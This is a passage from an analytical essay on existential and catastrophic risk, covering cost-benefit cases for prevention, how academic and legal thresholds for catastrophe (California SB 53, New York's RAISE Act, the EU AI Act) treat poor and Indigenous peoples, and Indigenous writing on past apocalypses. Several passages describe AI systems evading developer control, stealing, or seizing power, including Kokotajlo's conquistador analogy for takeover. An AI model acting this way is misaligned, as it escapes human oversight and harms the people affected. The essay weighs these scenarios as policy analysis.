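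4. They put a price on those lives using the "value of a statistical life". If each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, $7 million. This makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
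5. They assume that the government pays at once and gets the benefit only after ten years, and discount it by 7 percent a year. The benefit falls to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5-point cut in risk, the $11.8 million figure and a 3 percent discount rate. Under those assumptions, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

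The 0.1-point cut is the most doubtful number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one. Their claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of those worlds is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. Someone who thinks the total risk is only a tenth as large as they do would therefore need the package to remove a third of it, which is a lot to expect.

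The AI part is easier to justify because it costs so little. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while more than nine-tenths of their itemised budget is for biological threats. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the decade's risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Someone can be very doubtful about AI catastrophe and still accept that. But this result supports spending on research, and is little help in judging a pause, whose main downside would not appear in a government's budget.

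Shulman and Thornley also conflate two meanings of existential risk. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including a permanent dystopia in which most people might stay alive, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as a risk of at least five billion deaths. This does not defeat their argument, because the package needs to reduce the risk only slightly, but it does mean that their calculation relies partly on the disputed concept it was supposed to avoid.

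Cost-benefit analysis also depends on contested values. Loi and colleagues object that it leaves no room for rights that benefits elsewhere cannot outweigh. Willingness to pay rises with income, so an official who used each country's own figures would value a Bangladeshi's safety below an American's. And at a 7 percent discount rate, a death a century from now counts for less than one eight-hundredth of a death today, which many people who reject longtermism would find callous. Still, American agencies accept these values when they regulate cars and chemicals, and applying them to catastrophe is no less neutral.

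Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, and the paper gives longtermists advice on how to approach governments. A suspicious reader may think that Shulman and Thornley have found a public reason for something they wanted anyway. On Patten's test, though, the state's fundamental reason is what matters. If a legislature funds the package to protect its citizens, the advocates' private hopes for the far future do not make the law partisan. Shulman and Thornley also ask longtermists to keep to this standard in private lobbying and not push for more once governments have met it.

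### What is lost without longtermism

The cost-benefit argument supports much more spending than governments have been willing to provide, but only up to a limit. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would have reason to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents are trained to restart civilisation, and voters would remove that government from office.

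Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists would lose little by accepting the lower budget, because the best measures come first and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, removing half a percentage point of risk, and an early-warning system might halve the second. But if the warning system is already running, safer laboratories would remove only a quarter of a point. The example illustrates why returns diminish, but not how fast they do so in reality.

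Three things are hard to defend by counting only living people.

If we count only people alive today, preventing catastrophe competes with other ways of saving and improving lives rather than taking priority over everything else. It will often be the better choice, because governments have spent so little on it. But a country that had already bought the cheap protections would have to weigh the next one against building a hospital.

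In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. If only people alive today count, the difference between peace and the first war is much greater, because the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second would kill 82 million more.

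Someone can reject longtermism and still think that the end of humanity would be a further loss, perhaps out of duty to past generations or because humanity is valuable in itself. Cremer and Kemp mention such views and point out that they support continuing humanity but not creating as many people as possible. These views are common enough to matter in politics, but they don't give humanity's survival a numerical value that outweighs everything else.

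**Unrealised potential.** If people never settle another planet, no one alive today need die or lose anything they now have. Some people would be disappointed, and a government could consider their wishes as it does those of people who love wilderness. Shulman and Thornley suggest this approach for refuges, which would save few people now alive but might allow civilisation to recover. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Under this approach, concern for the far future is one preference among many, and its funding depends on how many people share it and how strongly.

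How many people share the longtermist view of extinction depends on how researchers ask. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50 percent when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Cremer and Kemp cite the survey as a reason for caution, because the answers depend so heavily on the framing. The results suggest that the longtermist view is less alien to ordinary people than its critics imply, but they are poor evidence that most people would pay much to act on it.

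### Does it matter where the argument came from?

Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres trace the problem further back in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, has its moral roots in Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements whose members often hope for a future transformed by technology. Gebru and Torres say that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability for the harm their systems do.

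Even if this history is right, it doesn't refute the case for preventing extinction, because a eugenicist can be right about a danger. People also worried about extinction before longtermism had a name. As The New York Review of Books recounts, the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in 1982 that nuclear war might destroy the ozone layer and make human life impossible. The following year, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues warned of a "nuclear winter", and their work helped persuade Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals.

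But the origins of an argument can affect what its supporters choose to study. Nuclear war is a good example because the evidence comes from Shulman and Thornley, who are not hostile to longtermism. On Ord's figures, the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century is about 5 percent, but the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe is only 0.1 percent. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a strong longtermist with a fixed budget would move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics, whereas a government that wanted to save living people would not. Crary similarly objects that MacAskill and Ord treat climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to end humanity, though it is already killing people and driving them from their homes.

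Loi and colleagues suggest that longtermists have another blind spot. Human-rights violations might weaken democracy, a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate with other countries, and the world might then be unable to stop a catastrophe. Loi and colleagues think this path to collapse is about as plausible as one that starts with an AI system with the wrong goals. They think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but admit that establishing this bias would take empirical research.

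The choice of remedies also depends on values. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Researchers on biological risk, by contrast, are often willing to ban dangerous work. Cremer and Kemp suggest that people may treat the two risks differently because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future they want, while experiments on deadlier viruses are not. They don't prove this, and Ord could have practical reasons to think a halt would fail. But someone who wants to stay alive but not to become posthuman can reasonably ask why anyone should build the dangerous system at all.

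## Whose disasters fall below the threshold of catastrophe?

Extinction would kill everyone, so recognising it as a catastrophe requires no threshold. Every disaster in recorded history has killed only some people, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on where someone set the threshold. Critics say the people who set it were seldom those whose disasters were likely to fall below it.

### Bostrom's grid

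In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). People can recover from an "endurable" disaster or cope with it. A "terminal" one kills its victims or cripples them so badly that they can never live the sort of life they hoped for. His examples cover five of the six combinations of scope and intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
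|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom classes both genocide that annihilates a people and permanent enslavement as "local terminal" risks, and notes that such genocide happened to several American Indian nations. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though it might be terminal for the cities it struck.

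He then lists disasters from which people have learned to deal with danger, among them Bhopal, Chernobyl, AIDS, the Black Death and both world wars. They were tragic for the people affected, he writes, but for humankind as a whole even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He reasons that they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness, or decide the long-term fate of the species.

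Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods attack this passage in *Endgame Philosophy*. They think the threshold is uselessly high because nobody would be left to confirm that an event had met it. They also think Bostrom comes close to excusing the suffering of oppressed peoples for the sake of a consistent definition. They quote his caption to a 2013 graph of world population, on which the Spanish flu, the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

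Part of this complaint is unfair. Bostrom says an endurable disaster may still be unacceptable. His example is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, which he calls extremely horrible. He also grants, by calling genocide "terminal", that its victims may have nothing left to recover.

The remark about ripples is harder to defend, because it is a judgement of size, which depends entirely on the measure. If we add up all human suffering and happiness, almost nothing short of extinction makes much difference. But few people would describe the Holocaust as a smaller event than a decade of modern road accidents, though it was by a simple count of deaths, since road accidents kill more than a million people a year.

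Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide threatens the species, because its perpetrators want to remove some ways of being human from the earth and make everyone else live by new rules. They cite Hannah Arendt's description of the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. Bostrom could agree about a regime that conquered the world and lasted for ever, because his definition already covers it. But most genocides, however clearly they show what people are capable of, end without endangering everyone else.

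Their argument works better as a point about potential. If a genocide destroys a people, its language and customs disappear, and humanity permanently loses some of what it might have become. People who measure potential by the number of future lives will think this loss tiny, but those who measure it by the variety of ways people can live may think it drastic. Bostrom's definition does not specify which measure to use.

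### The cut-offs in use

Many researchers now study a broader class of "global catastrophic risks", which includes disasters that humanity would survive. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found no definition that everyone accepts and described the best-known numerical thresholds as arbitrary.

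The most widely used threshold for a global catastrophe comes from a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. They wrote that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, but left the range between them vague. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues raised this to a quarter and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The forum post *Civilizational vulnerabilities* quotes Bostrom as defining another term, "civilizational devastation", by the death of 15 percent of people or an equally bad economic collapse.

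Legislators have set far lower thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York copied this definition in its amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the governor had reportedly threatened to veto the state's own bill or replace its whole text with California's, and the compromise kept only some of the original provisions.

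Under New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

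The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without specifying a death toll or sum of money. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models, significantly affect the Union market, and be able to spread at scale. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| Term | Deaths | Money | Other conditions |
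|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk (2002) | Everyone, unless humanity survives but loses its potential | None | Permanent |
| Global catastrophe (2008) | 10 million is enough, 10,000 too few | $10 trillion is enough, $10 billion too little | Global in scale |
| Global catastrophic risk (2016) | 10 percent of people, now about 820 million | None | None |
| Civilisational devastation | 15 percent, now about 1.2 billion | World output falls by more than half for over a decade | None |
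| Global catastrophic risk (2022) | 25 percent, now about 2 billion | None | Severe disruption of critical systems |
| Catastrophic risk, California and New York | More than 50, counting serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident, frontier model, listed conduct |
| Systemic risk, European Union | No number | No number | Highly capable general-purpose model, impact on the Union market |

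Hardly any event in history meets the academic thresholds for catastrophe. Covid-19 has killed about 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 20 million by higher estimates, so whether it reaches even the 2008 figure depends on which estimate is used. Governments with poor death registers miss the most deaths, which makes a disaster in a poor country look smaller than it was. Sundaram and Mani calculate that the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4 percent of the world's people, too few to count as a global catastrophe under the 10 percent rule.

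Kemp and his colleagues set the threshold at the death of 25 percent of humanity to separate unprecedented disasters from those that people have already lived through. That is sensible for researchers who want to study unprecedented disasters, but it excludes every past disaster and its victims. The death of everyone in Africa would also fall short, because the continent's population of about 1.5 billion is 18 percent of humanity.

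### Four disasters

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas. Indian authorities counted several thousand deaths and more than half a million injuries, but campaigners put the death toll much higher. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove about 700,000 into Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that violence killed at least 6,700 Rohingya in the first month.

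The fourth case is hypothetical and concerns Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people on nine low islands. A giant wave might kill everyone there at once, or everyone might leave safely before the sea covers the land.

| Disaster | Existential | 2008 book | 10 percent of humanity | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | California and New York, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, 1984 | No | No, or unclear on higher estimates | No | Yes | No |
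| Rwanda, 1994 | No | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| The Rohingya, 2017 | No | No, or unclear on higher estimates | No | Yes | No |
| Tuvalu, everyone killed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tuvalu, everyone evacuated | No | No | No | No | No |

In Bostrom's grid, the loss of Tuvalu is local and terminal if the Tuvaluans cannot carry on as a people somewhere else. Yet the evacuation would fall below every numerical threshold for catastrophe, because the nation would lose its land, graves and state without anyone dying.

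Every entry in the last column is "No" because none of these disasters involved a frontier model. That is not much of a fault in a law about AI. The more useful comparison is with similar disasters in which AI plays a part.

At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank and set off the reaction. If a frontier model had broken into the plant's control system without human supervision and let the water in, that would be a cyberattack with thousands of victims in a single incident, so a foreseeable risk of it would count as catastrophic. If a small program that scheduled repairs had instead caused the disaster by repeatedly postponing a critical one, the same people would die, but the risk would fall outside the law.

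A Rwandan radio station broadcast the names of people to kill. If officials had used a frontier model to compile the names and write the scripts, the model would have worked under human supervision, followed its users' instructions and made none of the listed weapons. Incitement is not on New York's list of crimes. A court would also have to decide whether a hundred days of killing by thousands of people was one incident.

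The Rohingya case involved AI, since Facebook's software chose which posts to show people, and critics argue that it favoured the most inflammatory ones. United Nations investigators found that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and in 2018 the company admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Yet the best-known case in which critics connect AI with mass killing fails all three conditions, because a system that ranks posts is not a general-purpose model trained with enormous computing power, the hatred built up over years, and soldiers did the killing.

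New York's act also leaves "single incident" undefined. Suppose a model's bad advice kills one person a week for two years. The act's list of conduct does not include bad advice, but even if it did, a prosecutor might treat the flaw in the model as one incident with 104 deaths, while the company would surely argue for 104 incidents with one death each. Slow harms tend to fall below the cut-off for this reason, even if they kill more people than a sudden one.

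### A billion dollars in two places

California produces about $4.1 trillion in goods and services a year, or $1 billion about every two hours. Tuvalu produces about $60 million a year and would need almost seventeen years to produce $1 billion.

Even if everything owned in Tuvalu were worth five times the country's annual output, destroying all of it would cost $300 million. A court that put a high price on the country's fishing rights might reach a larger figure, since New York also counts intangible property. On any ordinary valuation, though, the loss of all property in Tuvalu would not meet the money trigger.

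Theft shows the bias most clearly, because it is on the list of conduct. A model that escaped supervision and stole $26 from every Californian would take just over $1 billion and meet the test, though its victims would barely notice the loss. If it emptied every bank account in Tuvalu, it would almost certainly fall short, even though people there might go hungry.

The bias is limited because the law covers any disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, however little they owned, as well as any that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The money trigger is therefore unfair to poor places only when a disaster ruins people but falls below the casualty threshold. New York's legislators also removed one obvious distortion by excluding any fall in the value of a company's shares.

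The academic monetary thresholds have the same bias on a larger scale. African countries together produce about $3 trillion a year, so every business on the continent could stop work for three years and the lost output would still be less than $10 trillion. If world output had to fall by half, the complete collapse of African economies would reduce it by less than 3 percent.

### Counting heads and counting shares

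Under a threshold set at a fixed number of deaths, people count equally wherever they live. The New York act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be there, so fifty-one victims in Tuvalu count as much as fifty-one in Manhattan.

A cut-off of 10 percent of the world's population, by contrast, excludes the destruction of almost any single people, rich or poor. Only India and China have more than a tenth of humanity within their borders, so the loss of any other country's entire population would not reach the cut-off. This complicates the charge of Western bias, because even the deaths of all 340 million or so people in the United States would fall short.

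Critics can fairly say that most of the people affected by the choice of measure had no part in making it. Sundaram and Mani searched the English-language literature on existential and global catastrophic risk and found that authors in the United States and Britain wrote 64.8 percent of it. Africa accounted for 1.1 percent, South America for 3.4 percent, and southern and south-eastern Asia for 3.6 percent. The search would miss work in other languages, but the imbalance is very large.

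One could instead measure a disaster by the share of a people it kills. The Rwandan genocide killed about 0.01 percent of humanity, but roughly a tenth of Rwandans and perhaps three-quarters of the Tutsi in the country. This measure reflects a loss that a body count misses, because when most of a people die, the survivors also lose the community that spoke their language, kept their customs and would have brought up their children.

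The share of a people killed would be a poor substitute for the number of deaths. By this measure, the death of 5,000 Tuvaluans, half the nation, would count as a far worse disaster than the death of 5 million Indians, about a third of one percent of theirs. Somebody would also have to decide which groups count as peoples, and governments that persecute a minority often deny that it is a people. The Genocide Convention of 1948 sets no percentage. It defines the crime by an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part", a test that is useful for judging massacres but not accidents, which involve no such intent.

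### Unequal vulnerability

All these cut-offs measure a disaster by its results. A different criticism concerns its causes, and begins with Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They largely accept Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid, but think researchers have concentrated too much on single spectacular events that could bring it about. Borrowing from the study of natural disasters, they write risk as a product:

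Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in buildings, institutions or habits that makes people more likely to succumb to it. Exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A strong earthquake in an empty desert is a hazard without exposure, while a city of well-built towers on a fault line is exposed but not very vulnerable.

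Suppose, with invented numbers, two countries each have a 10 percent chance of a cyberattack on their electricity supply, and half of each population depends on that supply. In the first country, hospitals have generators, and an attack would kill 1 percent of those people. In the second, hospitals have no generators, and it would kill 10 percent. The average risk of death is 0.05 percent in the first country and 0.5 percent in the second, although the attack is the same.

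Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for air and food. Others come from failing to act, such as when governments build no defence against asteroids. Carelessness creates others, such as when farmers everywhere plant the same few staple crops. A few are deliberate. For example, a country that keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war because it hopes to deter attackers.

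"Governing Boring Apocalypses" uses the phrase "boring apocalypses" for disasters in which a society collapses through a series of small shocks that its institutions are too weak to absorb. The paper also warns that a neat technical fix can give politicians an excuse to leave those institutions alone. However, it still focuses on the survival of humanity as a whole.

Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, apply the idea to particular populations. They argue that people in the Global South are more vulnerable than others, partly because of colonial history, and that companies and governments in the North are making them more so. The results are what they call "existentially adverse outcomes", which they consider equal in magnitude and moral significance to the disasters that existential-risk researchers predict. They describe three kinds:

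- Military. The North develops autonomous weapons and mostly uses them in the South. Singh and Vale cite United Nations experts who reported that fighters in Libya had used weapons able to pursue targets without further instructions.
- Economic. Chatbots may replace call-centre workers in countries such as the Philippines, where governments have less money to support people who lose their jobs. Singh and Vale cite a report that companies used bots less than 10 percent of the time before the Covid pandemic and almost 25 percent by 2021.
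- Environmental. Companies take minerals for AI hardware largely from the South and send much of the electronic waste back there, often to places where regulation is weak.

Singh and Vale's general point about vulnerability is sound, but their claim of equal magnitude goes well beyond their evidence. They cite a newspaper headline about Libya that a drone "may have acted on its own", and much of the evidence about civilian deaths concerns drones that people piloted. Losing a job in Manila can be a disaster for a family, and in a country without unemployment pay it can threaten their lives. But Singh and Vale don't estimate how many people would die, and the Philippine economy as a whole could recover.

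Singh and Vale's most interesting argument uses Bostrom's own category of "flawed realisation", a future that is technologically mature but irremediably flawed. They say that if humanity reaches technological maturity but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations in the process, that should count as a flawed realisation. Bostrom could answer that poverty is not irremediable, but he would find it harder to say this of a people who had died out or an island that had disappeared.

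### What a threshold is for

Defenders of the cut-offs can reply that these critics mistake a rule for a judgement of worth. International rules require a ship that carries 100 or more people on a long voyage to have a doctor on board. Nobody concludes from this that the lives of 99 sailors are worthless. The rule-makers had to decide when to impose an expensive requirement, and they chose a round number.

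The AI laws work in much the same way. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The cut-off determines what they must look for, but not whether a victim gets compensation. In New York, victims can't sue under the act.

The legal cut-off of 50 deaths is also extremely low by academic standards, compared with 10 million in the 2008 book. Legislators lowered it from more than 100 deaths in an earlier version of SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer must report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. The developer has 72 hours to do so in New York and normally 15 days in California.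 The European rules on reporting serious incidents also cover a single death.

These laws also leave other laws in force. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 targets catastrophic risk rather than bias, misinformation or loss of privacy. Other laws deal with those problems, and the New York act states that its duties add to existing ones. A Californian unfairly refused a job by an algorithm can still sue under discrimination law.

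This is a good answer for that Californian. It helps less with Bostrom's remark about ripples, which assigns no duties and only describes the size of past disasters. It also fails wherever the other laws do not cover the victims.

Bhopal's survivors had legal protection but got little from it. They sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States, but in 1986 a judge sent the case to India. Three years later the company settled for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each injured person. The Rohingya had even less protection, because Myanmar denied most of them citizenship and its army was attacking them. In 2021 refugees sued Facebook's parent company in California, where federal law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post.

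The European rules can also fail to cover harm outside Europe. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union, and the definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market. Severe harm that a model caused only in Bangladesh might not count, and Bangladeshis cannot vote for the parliament that could change the rule.

The military examples in Singh and Vale's essay show the widest gap. New York and California both exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and the European AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. If an American strike guided by a frontier model killed 60 villagers by mistake, and American law permitted the strike, the risk would not count as catastrophic under either state's act. The laws of war would still apply, but the villagers' families could rarely enforce them, because the United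 States would generally be immune from suit in their own courts and American judges usually refuse to hear such claims.

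## What follows if the apocalypse has already happened to some peoples?

Most warnings about AI put the catastrophe in the future. Several Indigenous writers in North America put theirs in the past and describe the present as its aftermath. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), argues that stories of a climate apocalypse still to come can erase peoples whose societies colonisers have already torn apart. (The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the period in which people have changed the whole planet.)

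### Life after the end of a world

Whyte is Potawatomi, one of the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes. Under his ancestors' system of government, different clans, lodges and bands held authority in different seasons. American settlers claimed title to the land, passed laws to end this system and dismissed the leadership of women. Whyte thinks his ancestors would have taken a description of the present for dystopian science fiction, because their descendants have so little power to decide things together. In another essay, Whyte (2018) writes that the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles in the nineteenth century, to what are now Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to adjust quickly to a different climate and unfamiliar plants and animals.

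Lawrence Gross, a scholar from the White Earth reservation in Minnesota, argues that the Anishinaabe there saw their world end early in the twentieth century. He calls the result "postapocalypse stress syndrome". Garcia (2015) discusses Gross's book, *Anishinaabe Ways of Knowing and Being*, in an article of the same name. Garcia explains that, besides the troubles of individuals, the syndrome includes the collapse of institutions and the loss of the worldview that used to make sense of people's lives. Much of the book is about how the Anishinaabe are rebuilding.

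In *Indigenous Genocide and Reanimation, Settler Apocalypse and Hope* (2023), the Dakota scholar Kim TallBear dates her people's apocalypse to 1862, when they fought a war against settlers in Minnesota. Starvation, executions, imprisonment and forced resettlement followed, and she counts eight generations of Dakota since. By "settler apocalypse" she means the collapse that other North Americans now fear or mourn as the climate warms and American power declines. She writes that these North Americans seem surprised, while the Indigenous communities she knows feel no new despair.

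Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, come closest to the debate about AI, because they study popular writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risk. They ask whose world its writers expect to end, and conclude that the genre is concerned with "securing white futures" rather than with the future in general.

Whyte, Gross and TallBear were writing about colonial rule and climate change, so applying their arguments to AI extends them. Whyte allows that his may be relevant to other crises. The best-known Indigenous writing on AI is mostly about other questions, such as whether people can have kinship with machines and who should control recordings of a language. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech-recognition software partly to keep large technology companies from getting such recordings.

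The claim that the apocalypse has already happened can mean that colonisers destroyed whole societies, or that a people's world can end while humanity survives. It can also mean that people have used talk of emergency to take Indigenous land, or that survivors know something useful about life after a collapse. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and each has different implications for AI.

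### The Americas after 1492

Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published estimates of regional populations. They calculated that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas before 1492 and that the population fell by 90 percent, to about 6 million, over the next century.

These figures are uncertain because nobody took a census before Europeans arrived. Europeans reached Mexico in 1519 but made no comprehensive count until 1568, by which time epidemics had killed a large part of the population. Estimates of Mexico's population before their arrival range from under 3 million to over 52 million. For the whole hemisphere, the middle half of the estimates that Koch and colleagues calculated runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Two earlier reconstructions they list start from about 41 million people and put the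 loss at 65 and 76 percent, or roughly 27 and 31 million.

PRI (2019) calls this the deadliest event in history relative to the number of people then alive. That is doubtful because some estimates for the Black Death across Europe, Asia and North Africa are higher. If the world had about 500 million people in 1500, the deaths in the Americas were equivalent to 11 percent of that number on the main estimate, and 5 or 6 percent on the two lower ones. The loss of most of the people on two continents therefore passes the 10 percent threshold for a global catastrophe only on the main estimate.

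The loss also affected the rest of the planet. Koch and colleagues estimate that vegetation grew back on 56 million hectares of abandoned land, an area about the size of France, and absorbed enough carbon to lower atmospheric carbon dioxide by about 3.5 parts per million. TallBear follows Heather Davis and Zoe Todd in dating the Anthropocene to about 1610, when carbon dioxide was near its lowest. She argues that "Indigenous apocalypses lead to planetary apocalypse". The regrowth cooled the Earth, so it didn't cause the present warming. Her stronger evidence is that settlers built an economy of mines, farms and factories on the emptied land, and that this economy now helps to warm the planet.

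People who fear AI can reply that this history supports them, because it is evidence that enormous catastrophes do happen and that meeting a more powerful society can be fatal. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that a modest advantage in technology and experience might be enough for an AI system to seize power, since a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires within a few years of arriving.

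Disease caused most of the deaths, which weakens the analogy with a takeover. According to PRI, one explanation is that repeated epidemics struck people whose immune systems had evolved apart from those of Europe, Asia and Africa for 13,000 years. This makes the Americas a better precedent for an engineered pathogen, another danger that AI might increase. Kokotajlo anticipates the objection with his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean without help from new diseases. Even so, Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and wanted gold and land, and nobody knows whether a future AI system would have comparable goals.

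The history therefore makes a warning about AI somewhat more credible, but it also makes it harder to call the danger unprecedented. A speaker commits the erasure that Whyte describes if they use the fall of the Aztecs to frighten an audience about AI without mentioning that more than a million people in Mexico still speak the Aztecs' language.

### When one people's world ends

These writers use "world" to mean a people's ties to its land, animals, institutions, language and kin. Whyte reports that he and the policy analyst Preston Hardison often discuss how, when colonisers cut a people off from a plant or animal it depends on, the loss is, for that people, much like the extinction of the species. The religious-studies scholar Graham Harvey (2017), in *The World has Ended*, gives the example of the North American plains, where the slaughter of millions of bison ended a way of life along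 with the herds.

A world in this sense can end without anyone dying, and AI could help end one. Suppose a government uses automated listening to identify every household that speaks a minority language, and takes the children away. The language might have no speakers left within two generations. Like the evacuation of Tuvalu, this would fall below every cut-off based on deaths, though it could count as local and terminal on Bostrom's grid.

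Whyte's dystopia also resembles an outcome described by people who fear a loss of control, in which humanity survives but AI systems make all the important decisions and human institutions continue without any power. This is close to what Whyte says happened to the Anishinaabe, who are still alive but live under laws that others made and have little ability to protect the land around them. For someone who hasn't lived under such rule, his essay explains what is bad about that outcome better than a table of expected deaths does.

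But extinction would be worse than anything these writers describe, because it would leave no survivors to rebuild. In *After the End*, a 2026 University of Oxford podcast, a Navajo and Apache health researcher says that Indigenous peoples everywhere share a teaching from their ancestors, that they have always been here and always will be. Only human extinction would certainly prove this wrong. Whyte writes that he has yet to see an American or Canadian settler imagine a climate future more dire than what Indigenous peoples have already endured. Even if he is right about the climate, an AI disaster that killed everyone would be more dire.

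Mitchell and Chaudhury's phrase "securing white futures" is a poor description of preventing extinction. Whatever its supporters' motives, a measure that stops a machine from killing everyone protects the Dakota as well as the Swedes. The phrase better fits the other half of the definition of existential risk, the loss of humanity's potential, which for Ord includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation. He would presumably want survivors to recover something like the present industrial order. TallBear finds beauty in South Dakota farms abandoned after floods in the 1990s, where she now sees wetlands and birds of prey. She might regard it as a repair if industrial farming never recovered.

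Yet few people of any background would welcome the collapse itself. It would kill an insulin-dependent diabetic on a reservation as surely as one in Chicago, and TallBear accepts that Indigenous communities will suffer further. The dispute is over what society people should build or restore afterwards, and a concern for survival doesn't settle that.

### Emergency as a licence

The most serious challenge to survival-first framing comes from Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*. Whyte uses "crisis epistemology" for a way of knowing the world that rests on two presumptions. The first is that the present danger is unprecedented, so the past has few usable lessons. The second is that the danger is urgent, so harm to some people is regrettable but acceptable. Whyte argues that colonisers have often relied on both, sometimes with the best intentions.

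In the 1950s a dam on the Columbia River in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. American politicians defended such sacrifices by appealing to the Cold War and national security. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation" to the dam, by which he meant giving up the only way of life some of them knew.

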